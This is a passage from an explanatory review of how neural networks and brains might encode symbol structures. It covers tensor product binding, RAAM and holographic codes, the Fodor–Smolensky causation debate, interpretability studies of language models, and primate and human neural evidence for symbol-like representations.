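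A learner that learns from so little data must favour some conclusions from the start. Marcus gave the example of a rule that turns 2 into 2, 4 into 4, 6 into 6 and 8 into 8. People expect 7 to give 7, although a rule that leaves even numbers unchanged and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples equally well. Classical theorists attribute such preferences to built-in symbols and variables. Griffiths and colleagues answer that the right training can give a network similar preferences, but concede that this has worked only with data that symbolic systems generate, such as language, computer code and formal grammars.

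Children grow up with language too, and later learn arithmetic and writing, but they do not read millions of lines of code. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could become systematic on a child's experience. Networks trained on child-sized amounts of text or on first-person video do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

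## Encoding symbol structures in activation patterns

The networks trained on SCAN had to learn how to combine familiar words. Other researchers tried to design codes that would let a pattern of activation represent a combination of parts.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents John by the activations (1, 0) on two units and Mary by (0, 1) on the same units. The simplest way to represent both people at once is to add the patterns, which gives (1, 1) in either order. Addition therefore cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". More elaborate patterns do not help, because a sum never depends on the order of its terms.

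Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. The network has to bind each filler, such as John, to a role, such as the one who loves. The same problem causes the mix-ups of colour and shape in vision networks. McCoy and colleagues point out that it also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4. They borrow another example from Lewis Carroll, in which "I breathe when I sleep" does not mean "I sleep when I breathe".

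One solution is to give each role its own group of units. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for the letter it was pronouncing and three for the letters on each side, and each group had a separate unit for every letter. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, observed that the great majority of connectionist systems handled structured data this way, and that such groups are really registers, the fixed storage places of a conventional computer. The method is also open to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about separate units for John as lover and John as beloved.

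### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's alternative gives each role, like each filler, its own pattern. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. The resulting table of products is the tensor product of the two patterns. When a structure has several parts, the sum of their tables represents the whole. Smolensky called this a tensor product representation, and began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

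In this example, the lover role is (1, 0), the loved role is (0.6, 0.8), and the verb is left out. The first row of each table comes from the first number in the filler's pattern, and the second row comes from the second number.

| | John as lover | Mary as loved | Sum: John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Second row | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

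The two sentences now have different codes, although both use the same patterns for John, Mary and the two roles.

To find the lover, one multiplies each row by (1, −0.75) and adds the products. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1, and the second gives 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is exactly John. The same step applied to "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), which is Mary. This works because it turns the lover role into 1 and the loved role into 0, so whoever is loved drops out. Multiplying by (0, 1.25) does the reverse and recovers the one who is loved.

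Recovery is exact as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, so patterns of two numbers allow exact recovery for only two roles. If the sentence had a third role with the pattern (0.8, 0.6), multiplying by (1, −0.75) would return John's pattern plus 0.35 times the pattern of whoever filled the third role. The result would be blurred but still recognisable in most cases. Smolensky counted this as a merit, because a network of fixed size can represent longer and longer structures and lose accuracy gradually instead of failing at a set limit.

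Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes the network that carries out these operations. It has filler units, role units, and a binding unit for each filler-role pair, which makes four binding units in the example. Connections multiply the activation of a filler unit by that of a role unit and add the product to the binding unit. Presenting John with the lover role, and then Mary with the loved role, leaves the code for "John loves Mary" on the binding units. The network can also run in reverse. Given Mary's pattern and that code, it produces (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for the loved role.

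NETtalk's groups of units are a special case of this scheme. If the two roles had the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the table would hold only the lover and the second only the loved, like two registers. When the role patterns overlap, as in the example, some binding units are used for both roles.

This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about John as lover and John as beloved, because the same pattern for John goes into both tables. A network with patterns for a hundred names and two roles can encode all 10,000 ordered pairs of names without new units.

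### Codes of fixed size

The method needs many more units when structures contain other structures. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the table for "John loves Mary" fills the role of the thing known, so each number in the table is multiplied by each number in that role's pattern. With 100 numbers for each filler and 10 for each role, a simple clause needs 1,000 units, a clause inside a clause needs 10,000, and five levels need ten million. Bill's part of the sentence has only 1,000 numbers and the clause has 10,000, so the two cannot share the same units without some further arrangement. People understand the nursery rhyme about the dog, the cat and the rat without any sign of a tenfold increase in effort for each added clause.

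Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) is a network that learns to compress several patterns into one. It receives the patterns side by side and learns to reproduce them after passing them through a narrow hidden layer. In the version that Chalmers used, three patterns of 13 units each pass through 13 hidden units. If the network can rebuild all three patterns from the 13 hidden activations, those activations encode the combination. The code is as long as one input pattern, so the network can combine it with two more patterns, and so on, in principle to any depth. The output half of the network unpacks the codes one level at a time. But 13 units can distinguish only a limited number of structures, and small errors at one level carry over to the next.

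In the early 1990s, Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which compress the tensor product without learning by adding up the numbers along each diagonal of the table. The four numbers for "John loves Mary" become two, 1.8 (1 + 0.8) and 0.6 (0 + 0.6). Those for "Mary loves John" become 0.6 and 1.8, so the two sentences still have different codes.

The code loses information because many different tables have the same diagonal sums. Decoding uses a similar operation with the role's pattern. For the lover in "John loves Mary" it returns (1.8, 0.6), which resembles John much more than Mary. For the loved one it returns (1.56, 1.8), which is only slightly more similar to Mary than to John. Plate's codes are usable because they are hundreds of random numbers long, so the unwanted contributions mostly cancel, and because a separate memory stores every known pattern and replaces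 a noisy answer with the nearest one. Each extra part still adds noise, so a code of a given length can hold only a limited number of parts.

Chris Eliasmith has built models of the brain on this principle using "semantic pointers", compressed patterns that a network can bind to roles with Plate's operation and unpack when it needs the details. In 2012 Eliasmith and colleagues described Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million spiking neurons that does eight tasks, such as copying a digit it has seen or recalling a list. Like people, it remembers the first and last items better than the middle ones.

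Encoding structures in a fixed-size code adds noise, but this may be an advantage for a psychological theory. On the classical account, people struggle with deeply nested sentences because their memory is limited, whereas in a compressed code the limit comes from the format itself. Spaun's pattern of recall is some evidence that such limits resemble human ones, though only for lists, not nested sentences.

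### Containing parts and recovering them

A tensor product does not contain its parts in the way that the expression "A&B" contains "A". Whole patterns appear as rows in the example above only because its numbers are so simple. Suppose instead that John is (0.8, 0.6) and Mary is (0.6, −0.8). The table for "John loves Mary" then has the rows (1.16, 0.48) and (0.12, −0.64). John's pattern appears nowhere there, but multiplying the table by (1, −0.75) gives (0.8, 0.6).

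In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) called a representation concatenative if it literally contains its parts, as written sentences contain words. He called it functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build it from its parts and recover them. Concatenation is one way to meet the second condition, but not the only one.

Van Gelder's illustration uses a numbering scheme that the logician Kurt Gödel invented for formulas. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. The formula "not P" then gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. This number can be divided evenly by 2 three times and by 3 five times, so anyone can recover the two signs from it. But no part of the written numeral 1944 is a 3 or a 5, and van Gelder noted that nothing in it has the flat top that every 5 has.

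Van Gelder argued that classical theorists are committed to concatenation, because Newell and Simon require the symbols in an expression to be physically related to one another, which is possible only if they are all present. He wrote that "representations of structure need not be structured representations", so connectionists can accept that thoughts have structure and still reject the classical account of how the brain encodes it.

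### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Recovering the parts of an encoded structure may not be enough. If a network had to unpack a code before using it, the code would be just an unusual way of storing a classical expression. Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, tested whether a network could work on the code directly.

A RAAM learned to encode 250 sentences as patterns on 13 units and to decode them again. Of these, 125 were active sentences such as "John loves Michael", made from five names and five verbs, and 125 were their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". The passive sentences took more than one pass, because the network first had to compress "is loved" and "by John" and then combine the results with "Michael". A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, trained on 75 pairs and learned to convert the code for an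 active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart.

Chalmers then gave the second network the codes of the other 50 active sentences, and its output decoded to the correct passive sentence every time. A network trained to convert passive to active also made no errors. A network that had only memorised its 75 training pairs would have done no better than chance on new sentences.

The test is easier than its perfect score suggests, because the RAAM had already trained on every sentence and only the second network was tested on new ones. Chalmers had found that the RAAM generalised poorly when it trained on only a sample. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this weakness to the codes for individual words, and with better codes the same sentences gave perfect generalisation. The second network's training set, 75 of the 125 sentences, would also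 almost certainly have included every name in both positions, so the test meets only the weakest of Hadley's grades. Chalmers did not present the training as a model of learning, since people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to master the passive.

The experiment shows that a process can respond to the structure in a code without first writing out the parts. Tensor products show this more clearly, because the whole operation can be written down, whereas the 13 hidden units might separate John from Michael along the way. The operation replaces the two numbers in each row of a sentence's table, a and b, with 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. The row (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1, 0), so "John loves Mary" turns into "Mary loves John". The same four weights reverse any sentence of this form, whatever patterns stand for the two people, and the network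 never computes who they are.

### Can a part that is not there cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. By their definition, quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought*, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that the part physically occurs whenever the whole does. Writing "John loves Mary" always involves writing "John", but activating the code for "John loves Mary" does not activate the pattern for John.

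They concluded from this that the processes in Smolensky's network could not be responding to the structure. In a classical machine, a rule applies to a sentence because the symbol JOHN is there for it to act on. In Smolensky's network, only the activations of the binding units are there. A mathematician can calculate the patterns for John and the lover role from these activations, but the patterns themselves are absent and so cannot cause anything. They thought such a code at best represents a structure without having one.

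They added that the calculation has no unique answer. The table with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) can be split into John as lover plus Mary as loved. It can also be split into the pattern (1, 0.6) in a role (1, 0) plus the pattern (0, 0.8) in a role (0, 1), or in endless other ways.

In his 1990 paper, Smolensky argued that a network should process the code for a sentence as networks process everything else, by satisfying many weak constraints at once among the activations that make up the code. He did not aim to run symbolic rules on a network, because the resulting system would tolerate faulty hardware but be "just as brittle" as any symbolic program. He thought symbolic descriptions of the sentence were still worth taking seriously, because they are often useful and a few mental operations really are serial symbol manipulation.

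Smolensky addressed causation in a much longer reply in 1995. He conceded that the network's operations do not act on the parts, and that activations and weights cause its behavior. But he argued that because the code is a sum of products, one can prove what the network will do from facts about its fillers and roles, and a theory without them could not explain why it behaves systematically. McLaughlin (1997) responded only in part, in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, citing a lack of space to address all sixty-seven pages.

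Smolensky conceded more than he needed to. A chord of C, E and G travels through the air as one combined wave, and the pressure at any moment is a single number. A nearby tuning fork for E will still start to ring, but not if the player leaves out the E, so the E is a real part of the wave. The weights 1 and −0.75 work like the fork. They give John's pattern if John is the lover and Mary's if Mary is, so a change of lover makes a predictable difference to everything that happens next. "John is the lover" is a physical fact about several binding units together.

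The chord analogy also helps answer the objection that the code has no unique parts. A mathematician can split a wave in endless ways, but a tuning fork responds to one of them. Guarini makes the same point about classical machines. A reader could divide the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system divides it properly because its machinery treats spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network divides its activation pattern properly because its weights match its roles.

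If the parts are causes, Fodor and McLaughlin can take the other half of the original dilemma and say that the network implements a language of thought. Aydede thinks they should. On Aydede's view, whether a representation physically contains its parts is a detail of implementation, and a network that meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a classical system has a new and possibly exciting kind of language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise grants that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but argues that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

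Guarini disagrees, arguing that one system implements another only if the higher-level description is a complete and precise account of how the system changes from step to step, as a high-level program is for the computer that runs it. A classical process that reverses "John loves Mary" has to pick out the two names and exchange them. The four weights reverse the sentence in one step without picking out either name, so the classical description gives the correct result but misdescribes the process.

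This is partly a dispute over which side can claim the phrase "language of thought", and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that no major classicist had conceded anything in print. But Guarini's distinction has testable consequences. A mind that picked out and exchanged names should take longer when there are more names to move. A mind that transformed whole codes might take the same time however many names there were, but make more mistakes as the codes held more, and be more likely to confuse people or roles whose patterns were similar.

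Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity follow as a law is harder to meet. Guarini replies that they aimed it at connectionism in general, which does permit unsystematic networks, whereas a network built on tensor products that can encode "John loves Mary" must also be able to encode "Mary loves John". This is true, and it lets Smolensky explain the four-sentence language as well as the classical account does. But his explanation assumes that brains use such a code, just as the classical one assumes that thought has a grammar without gaps.

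Smolensky chose the codes by hand. Some connectionists thought this unnecessary because a network with the right learning rule would find its own way to represent sentences, as a child does. Smolensky answered that someone would still have to explain how the network did it, and that watching networks had never been enough to explain them. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues later tested whether networks that had learned their own representations were using tensor products.

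## The search for symbols inside trained networks and brains

Nobody chooses the patterns in a trained network or a brain, so researchers looking for symbols there must first decide what counts as a symbol. Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, used sameness, discrete categories and reuse as criteria for symbols in the brain. Research on artificial networks adds causal effect as a further criterion.

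- Sameness: the pattern for an item stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change, as JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
- Discrete categories: the system has a separate state for each symbol and jumps between these states even when its input changes smoothly. The column of a mercury thermometer represents temperature, but it can stop at any height, so it contains no symbols.
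- Reuse: the pattern occurs again when the item becomes part of a new combination.
- Causal effect: replacing one pattern with another changes behaviour as a change of symbol should. A mechanic can tell an engine's speed from its noise, but muffling the noise does not slow the car.

A tensor product code can meet all four criteria, so symbols in this sense would not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin.

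### Replacing a network's states with an equation

McCoy and colleagues began with a recurrent network that had learned to reverse short lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single pattern of activation, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that pattern alone.

They then wrote an equation that builds a tensor product representation of any list, with letters as fillers and positions as roles, and reshapes it to fit the network. They adjusted the numbers in the equation until its patterns were as close as possible to the encoder's, then fed the equation's patterns to the decoder in place of the encoder's. If the decoder still reversed new lists, the equation had captured everything the decoder needed.

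The researchers had to guess what the positions were. When they described each letter by its place counted from both ends of the list, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in all ten copies of the network. Counting only from the left worked poorly, as did giving every letter the same position, which records the letters but not their order. Describing a letter by its neighbours, as the 1986 past-tense network did, also worked less well, although it gave the equation 729 positions instead of 21. These failures matter because an equation that could fit any network would not be evidence of structure.

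The equation also worked for three other network designs and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving its two ends. Average accuracy never fell below 97.3%. An equation without positions also worked well when networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the letters' original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models with public weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. A language model has a separate state for every word, so they concentrated on the state at the full stop, the first that can reflect the whole sentence when a model reads from left to right. They trained an extra network to rebuild the sentence from this state. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time, both with the models' own states and with those given by the equation.

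With more complicated sentences, the extra network often did better with the equation's states than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it rebuilt 71% of sentences from the model's states and 96% from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states are noisy versions of a symbol structure, and that the equation removes the noise. This is plausible, because the extra network was trained only on the real states and must have learned to rely on something in them. But that something seems to be mainly word order, since positions based on grammar fitted these states much less well than positions counted from the two ends of the sentence.

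These results do not show that a language model itself uses the structure, since a separate network extracted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the states inside GPT-OSS with states calculated from the equation while the model worked on six tasks. It had to calculate sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, predict the output of a short program, and turn sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the states for the words and numbers of each problem at all 25 layers. Average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's normal score, which was 76% for logic, 94% for the passive and above 96% for the rest.

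The equation fitted best when it used positions suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and when each word's state also recorded the words before it.

### Editing one part of a state

A good approximation of a model's state does not prove that the model uses the structure in the equation, because any accurate enough copy will produce the same behaviour whether or not the model treats the state as having parts. A better test is to change one part of the state and leave the rest alone.

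In the network that reverses lists, one can take the state for Q M Z, subtract the equation's pattern for "Z in third place" and add its pattern for "U in third place". If the parts are real, the network should then behave as if it had read Q M U. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and the edits had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average. Replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 changes the right answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a whole relative clause, as in "the detective who recommended the astronauts", worked 95.8% of the time.

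Editing only the state of the word concerned worked almost as well for replacing an item but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store an item's identity mostly in one place and to spread information about its position over the states of many words.

The edits are strong evidence of a causal effect. To test for reuse, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the equation. For example, they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then tested it on sentences in which it was. If a network had an unrelated pattern for every pairing of word and position, the equation would place the unfamiliar items correctly only by chance, or one time in six with three such items. It did much better than chance for almost every network, though GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception.

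The networks themselves had been trained on these combinations, so the test shows only that their codes for familiar combinations are systematic. Networks often fail on new combinations. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for the combinations in its training. If so, the structure results from training on many combinations and does not explain how a network could handle a new one, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted structure to explain.

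The tasks were also narrow, consisting of short problems in a few fixed forms whose answers depended on how the items were arranged. Any network that solved them had to record the arrangement somehow, so the experiments provide evidence about how it does so, but not about how often language models rely on such codes in ordinary text. The equation also covers both a plain tensor product and compressed versions such as Plate's, so it cannot distinguish between them.

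### From words to variables and back

The equation describes a network's states but not the steps that produce and use them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in the language model Llama3-70B. They studied its attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer, and found three kinds that work in sequence.

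Suppose a model reads "cat pen cat" and then has to complete "cup hat". In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words and treat "cat" as A and "pen" as B, which makes the pattern ABA. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the pattern to predict that another A comes next. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A now stands for, "cup".

This is closer to a classical rule than anything in McCoy and colleagues' results, because the middle step works on the variables rather than particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training.

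In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch to find out what makes such mechanisms appear. In each problem, the network saw one complete sequence in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two words of another. The words were arbitrary and changed between problems.

To test for an abstract code, Li and Webb recorded the network's average state at the third word of ABA sequences and of ABB sequences. While the network read a new ABA sequence, they subtracted the ABA average from its state and added the ABB average. The words stayed the same, but a network that relied on an abstract code should now give the answer that ABB requires. They called the share of trials on which the network gave that answer the flip rate.

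| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that appear in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

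The networks with 200 examples had memorised them and failed on new problems. The network that learned two patterns with 100 words solved new problems well, but its flip rate was only 5% because it had found a statistical shortcut. When every word in a vocabulary of this size appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, networks failed once Li and Webb swapped the words' roles. Good performance on new problems of a familiar kind is therefore poor evidence of symbols. The shortcut did not always last, however, as the flip rate eventually rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies long after they had mastered the task.

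The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that attention lets transformers recombine what they have learned, but Li and Webb's feedforward network developed the abstract code without attention. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Transformers that used different weights at each position, or the same weights for queries, keys and values, also reached 100%. A version with a different way of comparing words averaged about 90%.

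Li and Webb got similar results in a task that links people to properties. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". Flip rates were again high with varied data, both in a transformer and in a network without attention.

This is good evidence that varied data can produce an abstract code in quite different networks, but the code may be less like a symbol than it appears. In the ABA task, the edit switches the network between two answers. An internal state that meant "copy the first word" or "copy the second word" would pass the same test without containing an A that could be used in other structures. Of the three kinds of head, only symbol abstraction heads appeared in Li and Webb's transformers. These networks instead kept the two new words in separate subspaces and, for one of the patterns, rotated the subspaces so that the right word reached the output. It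 is still unknown how the network without attention solves the task.

The networks also needed far more examples than infants seem to. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants then listened longer to new syllables when the pattern changed than when it stayed the same. They had already heard months of speech, but not 100,000 training examples of two patterns.

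### A rule on top of a shortcut

A network may also use a rule for some problems and a shortcut for others. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on 17-line symbolic programs, in which it had to find the value of a variable by following a chain of up to four assignments, such as w = j, j = k and k = 2. Each program also contained other chains as distractions.

The network first learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then found that the number on the first or second line was often correct, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Much later it learned to follow the chains and made almost no mistakes.

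Wu and colleagues traced the chain by changing the number at its start and finding which internal states carried the change forward. They found that the network kept numbers and variable names in different subspaces. Swapping only the part of a state that held the number changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping the part that held the variable name worked 87% of the time. One attention head helped with two successive steps of the chain, so the network seems to reuse the same operation instead of learning each step separately.

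The network still used its first-line shortcut. If the answer was on the first line, information about it usually went straight to the output, and the network followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail. A conventional program would follow the chain every time. The network's near-perfect scores did not show this difference, so a person who always gives the answer a rule requires may not always be using the rule either.

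### Monkeys that draw with their own strokes

Researchers cannot edit internal states in people and animals as precisely as in trained networks, but they can check whether brain activity has the sameness, categories and reuse that symbols require. Tian and colleagues trained two macaque monkeys to trace figures on a touchscreen with a finger. They rewarded accurate drawing with juice but did not show the monkeys which way to move. Each monkey settled on its own stroke for each simple shape, often different from the other monkey's, so the researchers could recognise its strokes in later drawings.

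The monkeys kept these strokes when shapes changed position or more than doubled in size. To test for categories, Tian and colleagues gradually changed one shape into another, such as a U into a circle. The monkeys drew their U stroke for images on one side of a boundary and their circle stroke for images on the other, whereas tracing the images would have produced shapes in between. They drew the same image at the boundary sometimes with one stroke and sometimes with the other. Experiments on language models usually lack a test of this kind, because words are already discrete.

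To test for reuse, the researchers showed the monkeys complicated new figures. More than 74% of the strokes they drew matched one of the monkey's own practised strokes, compared with fewer than 21% that matched the other monkey's and fewer than 43% that matched artificial strokes made by joining halves of the monkey's own. The monkeys therefore seem to have reused whole strokes.

Tian and colleagues recorded from eight regions of the frontal cortex while the monkeys drew, with about 48 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) in each region. Only the ventral premotor cortex, a region that helps to plan hand movements, clearly met all three criteria:

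- Sameness: while a monkey waited to draw, activity depended on the stroke it was planning and hardly at all on where the shape was. A decoder trained on one location could identify the planned stroke at others.
- Discrete categories: when the image was ambiguous, activity moved towards one of two separate states, depending on which stroke the monkey was about to draw.
- Reuse: activity just before a stroke was similar whether the monkey drew the shape alone or as part of a larger figure.

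Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, mostly reflected the shape's location. The primary motor cortex tracked the speed and direction of movement. The ventral premotor cortex followed the stroke the monkey planned, not the shape it was looking at, and did not track speed and direction in a general way. These results make it unlikely that the apparent symbols are just visual shapes or muscle commands.

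A network without a classical architecture can explain the categories. Neural activity took longer to separate when the image was ambiguous, as one would expect if two patterns competed until one suppressed the other. The Necker cube network settles on one view in much the same way. Tian and colleagues also note that the strokes may lack features of human symbol systems, such as rules that apply to their own results. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not change the activity to test whether the monkey then drew a different stroke.

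Rules for combining strokes may depend on another region, the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to sequence actions. According to *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex*, macaques learned to trace figures by repeating one shape, then a second, then a third, with varying numbers of repeats. They followed this order in new figures on the first attempt. Activity in the region reflected both the particular shape and its role, such as "the shape to repeat first", whatever shape filled that role. It also reflected how many repeats the monkey had made. A computer program that repeats an instruction a set number of times must keep track of similar information.

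### How similar is the same?

The criterion of sameness is harder to apply to speech. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, recorded brain activity in two people with paralysis who had electrodes implanted to help restore their speech. The participants heard nonsense words with three consonants, such as "kahnahsh", and waited for a signal before trying to say them. Before they began to speak, activity in some premotor areas carried information about all three consonants.

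Krasa and colleagues could partly predict this activity by adding a pattern for each consonant in its position. Four consonants in three positions require 12 patterns, whereas a separate pattern for every word would require 64. In one area, the sum explained 56.8% of the variation in average activity but only 13.3% on single trials.

If K had separate patterns in first and second place, Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about John as lover and John as beloved would apply. The patterns were related but not identical. In that area, a consonant's patterns in the second and third positions had a similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the first and second positions was 0.30, and the patterns for the first and third positions were not reliably alike in any area.

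A code with one fixed pattern per consonant would give a similarity of 1, and completely separate codes for each position would give 0. A tensor product with overlapping roles gives something in between. If the lover role is (1, 0) and the loved role is (0.6, 0.8), the codes for John in the two roles have a similarity of 0.6. So the results fit a tensor product, but a stricter test is whether moving from one position to another changes every consonant's pattern in the same way, as a tensor product predicts.

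### Reusing parts of a task

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for reuse in whole tasks. Two monkeys judged images that varied in shape and colour, and answered by looking towards a corner of the screen. They judged shape and answered along one diagonal in the shape task, and judged colour and answered along the other diagonal in the colour task. A mixed task combined the colour judgement with the eye movements of the shape task.

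A decoder trained to read the colour category from prefrontal activity in the colour task also worked in the mixed task, although the monkeys had to look in different directions in the two tasks. A decoder for eye movements trained in the shape task worked in the mixed task too. During the mixed task, the colour signal appeared first, and its strength on a given trial predicted the strength of the eye-movement signal that followed. So the brain seems to have built the mixed task from parts it used in the other two.

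The monkeys had to work out for themselves when the task changed. As they recognised the switch from judging shape to the mixed task, the colour decoder's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, while the shape decoder's fell from 53% to 49%, about the level of guessing. The brain therefore seems to strengthen the part of a task it needs and weaken the others.

These effects are modest and come from three tasks that the monkeys had practised for months. Colour signals carried over less well in most of the other regions, and some earlier studies found separate codes for separate tasks. The results are also better evidence of reuse than of symbols. Artificial networks trained on several tasks also reuse parts of what they have learned, and a signal that strengthens and weakens gradually need not be discrete.

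### Running a program in the head

In the human experiment closest to a classical theory of reasoning, people had to carry out a short program mentally. Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, taught people a chart of 12 objects, each standing for an instruction about a cartoon face. A newspaper might mean "swap the hat" and lead to a spaceship, which might lead to a piano or a key depending on which hat the face now wore. People learned the links between objects on one day and the instructions on the next. On the third day they saw a starting object and a face, and had up to 20 seconds to work through three or four instructions in their heads.

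The researchers analysed data from 29 people, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained decoders to recognise the activity that each object evoked, and looked for the same activity while people were thinking. On trials where people later answered questions about the program correctly, the activity for objects on the correct path reappeared in rapid sequences, with objects about 80 milliseconds apart. People who did badly overall also replayed wrong paths.

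Each object's pattern came with a pattern for its instruction. The kind of instruction, such as "swap", appeared about 10 to 30 milliseconds after the object, and the feature it applied to, such as "hat", after about 60. The researchers tested the instruction decoders on objects left out of their training, to make sure that the decoders were not just detecting the object again. For instructions that changed the face, a pattern for the new feature followed about 110 to 120 milliseconds later. Instructions that only chose the next object did not produce this pattern.

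On this evidence, the brain may use timing to bind an item to its role, as von der Malsburg suggested for vision. The order of events also resembles that of a program, which reads an instruction and then produces its result. But the objects reappeared mostly in reverse order, which is not how a program would run. Veselic and colleagues point out that rats also replay recent routes backwards, probably to strengthen what they have just learned, so some of the replay may have served learning rather than reasoning.

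The signals were also faint. Each feature of the face had two possible values, and the decoders identified the right one only 56% to 64% of the time in initial tests. After replay, activity reflected the path through the program more strongly, but Veselic and colleagues accept that this does not prove that replay helps people to reason. A causal test would change a replayed instruction and check whether the person gave the altered program's answer, as McCoy and colleagues could do with GPT-OSS.

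## Proposals for reconciling the two accounts

Evidence of symbol-like structure in networks and brains is compatible with several views of how the classical and connectionist accounts are related. A symbolic program might describe a mind exactly, roughly or only in part. It might describe the problems a mind solves but not how it solves them, or it might describe nothing real. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure could not be their main disagreement with Fodor and Pylyshyn. The remaining question is how closely a symbolic description fits, and what it describes.

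### Exact implementation

On the implementationist view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionists should accept, the mind runs a symbolic program on a network. If so, a psychologist who knows the program can predict behaviour without knowing anything about the network, except when the network fails or runs out of memory.

The view needs a strict definition of "runs", because a loose one makes it trivial. In 1990 Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's steps. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper from 1993, replied that a physical system implements a program only if its states reliably cause one another in the way the program's states follow one another, and that this must hold for every state the program could be in, including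 those that never occur. A program with 1,000 memory cells, each holding one of ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a wall has practically no chance of making the right transition from all of them.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation through interventions. For a system to implement a program, changing part of the system must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the program. Their example is a program that receives four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two digits match and whether the last two match, then answers yes if both checks gave the same result.

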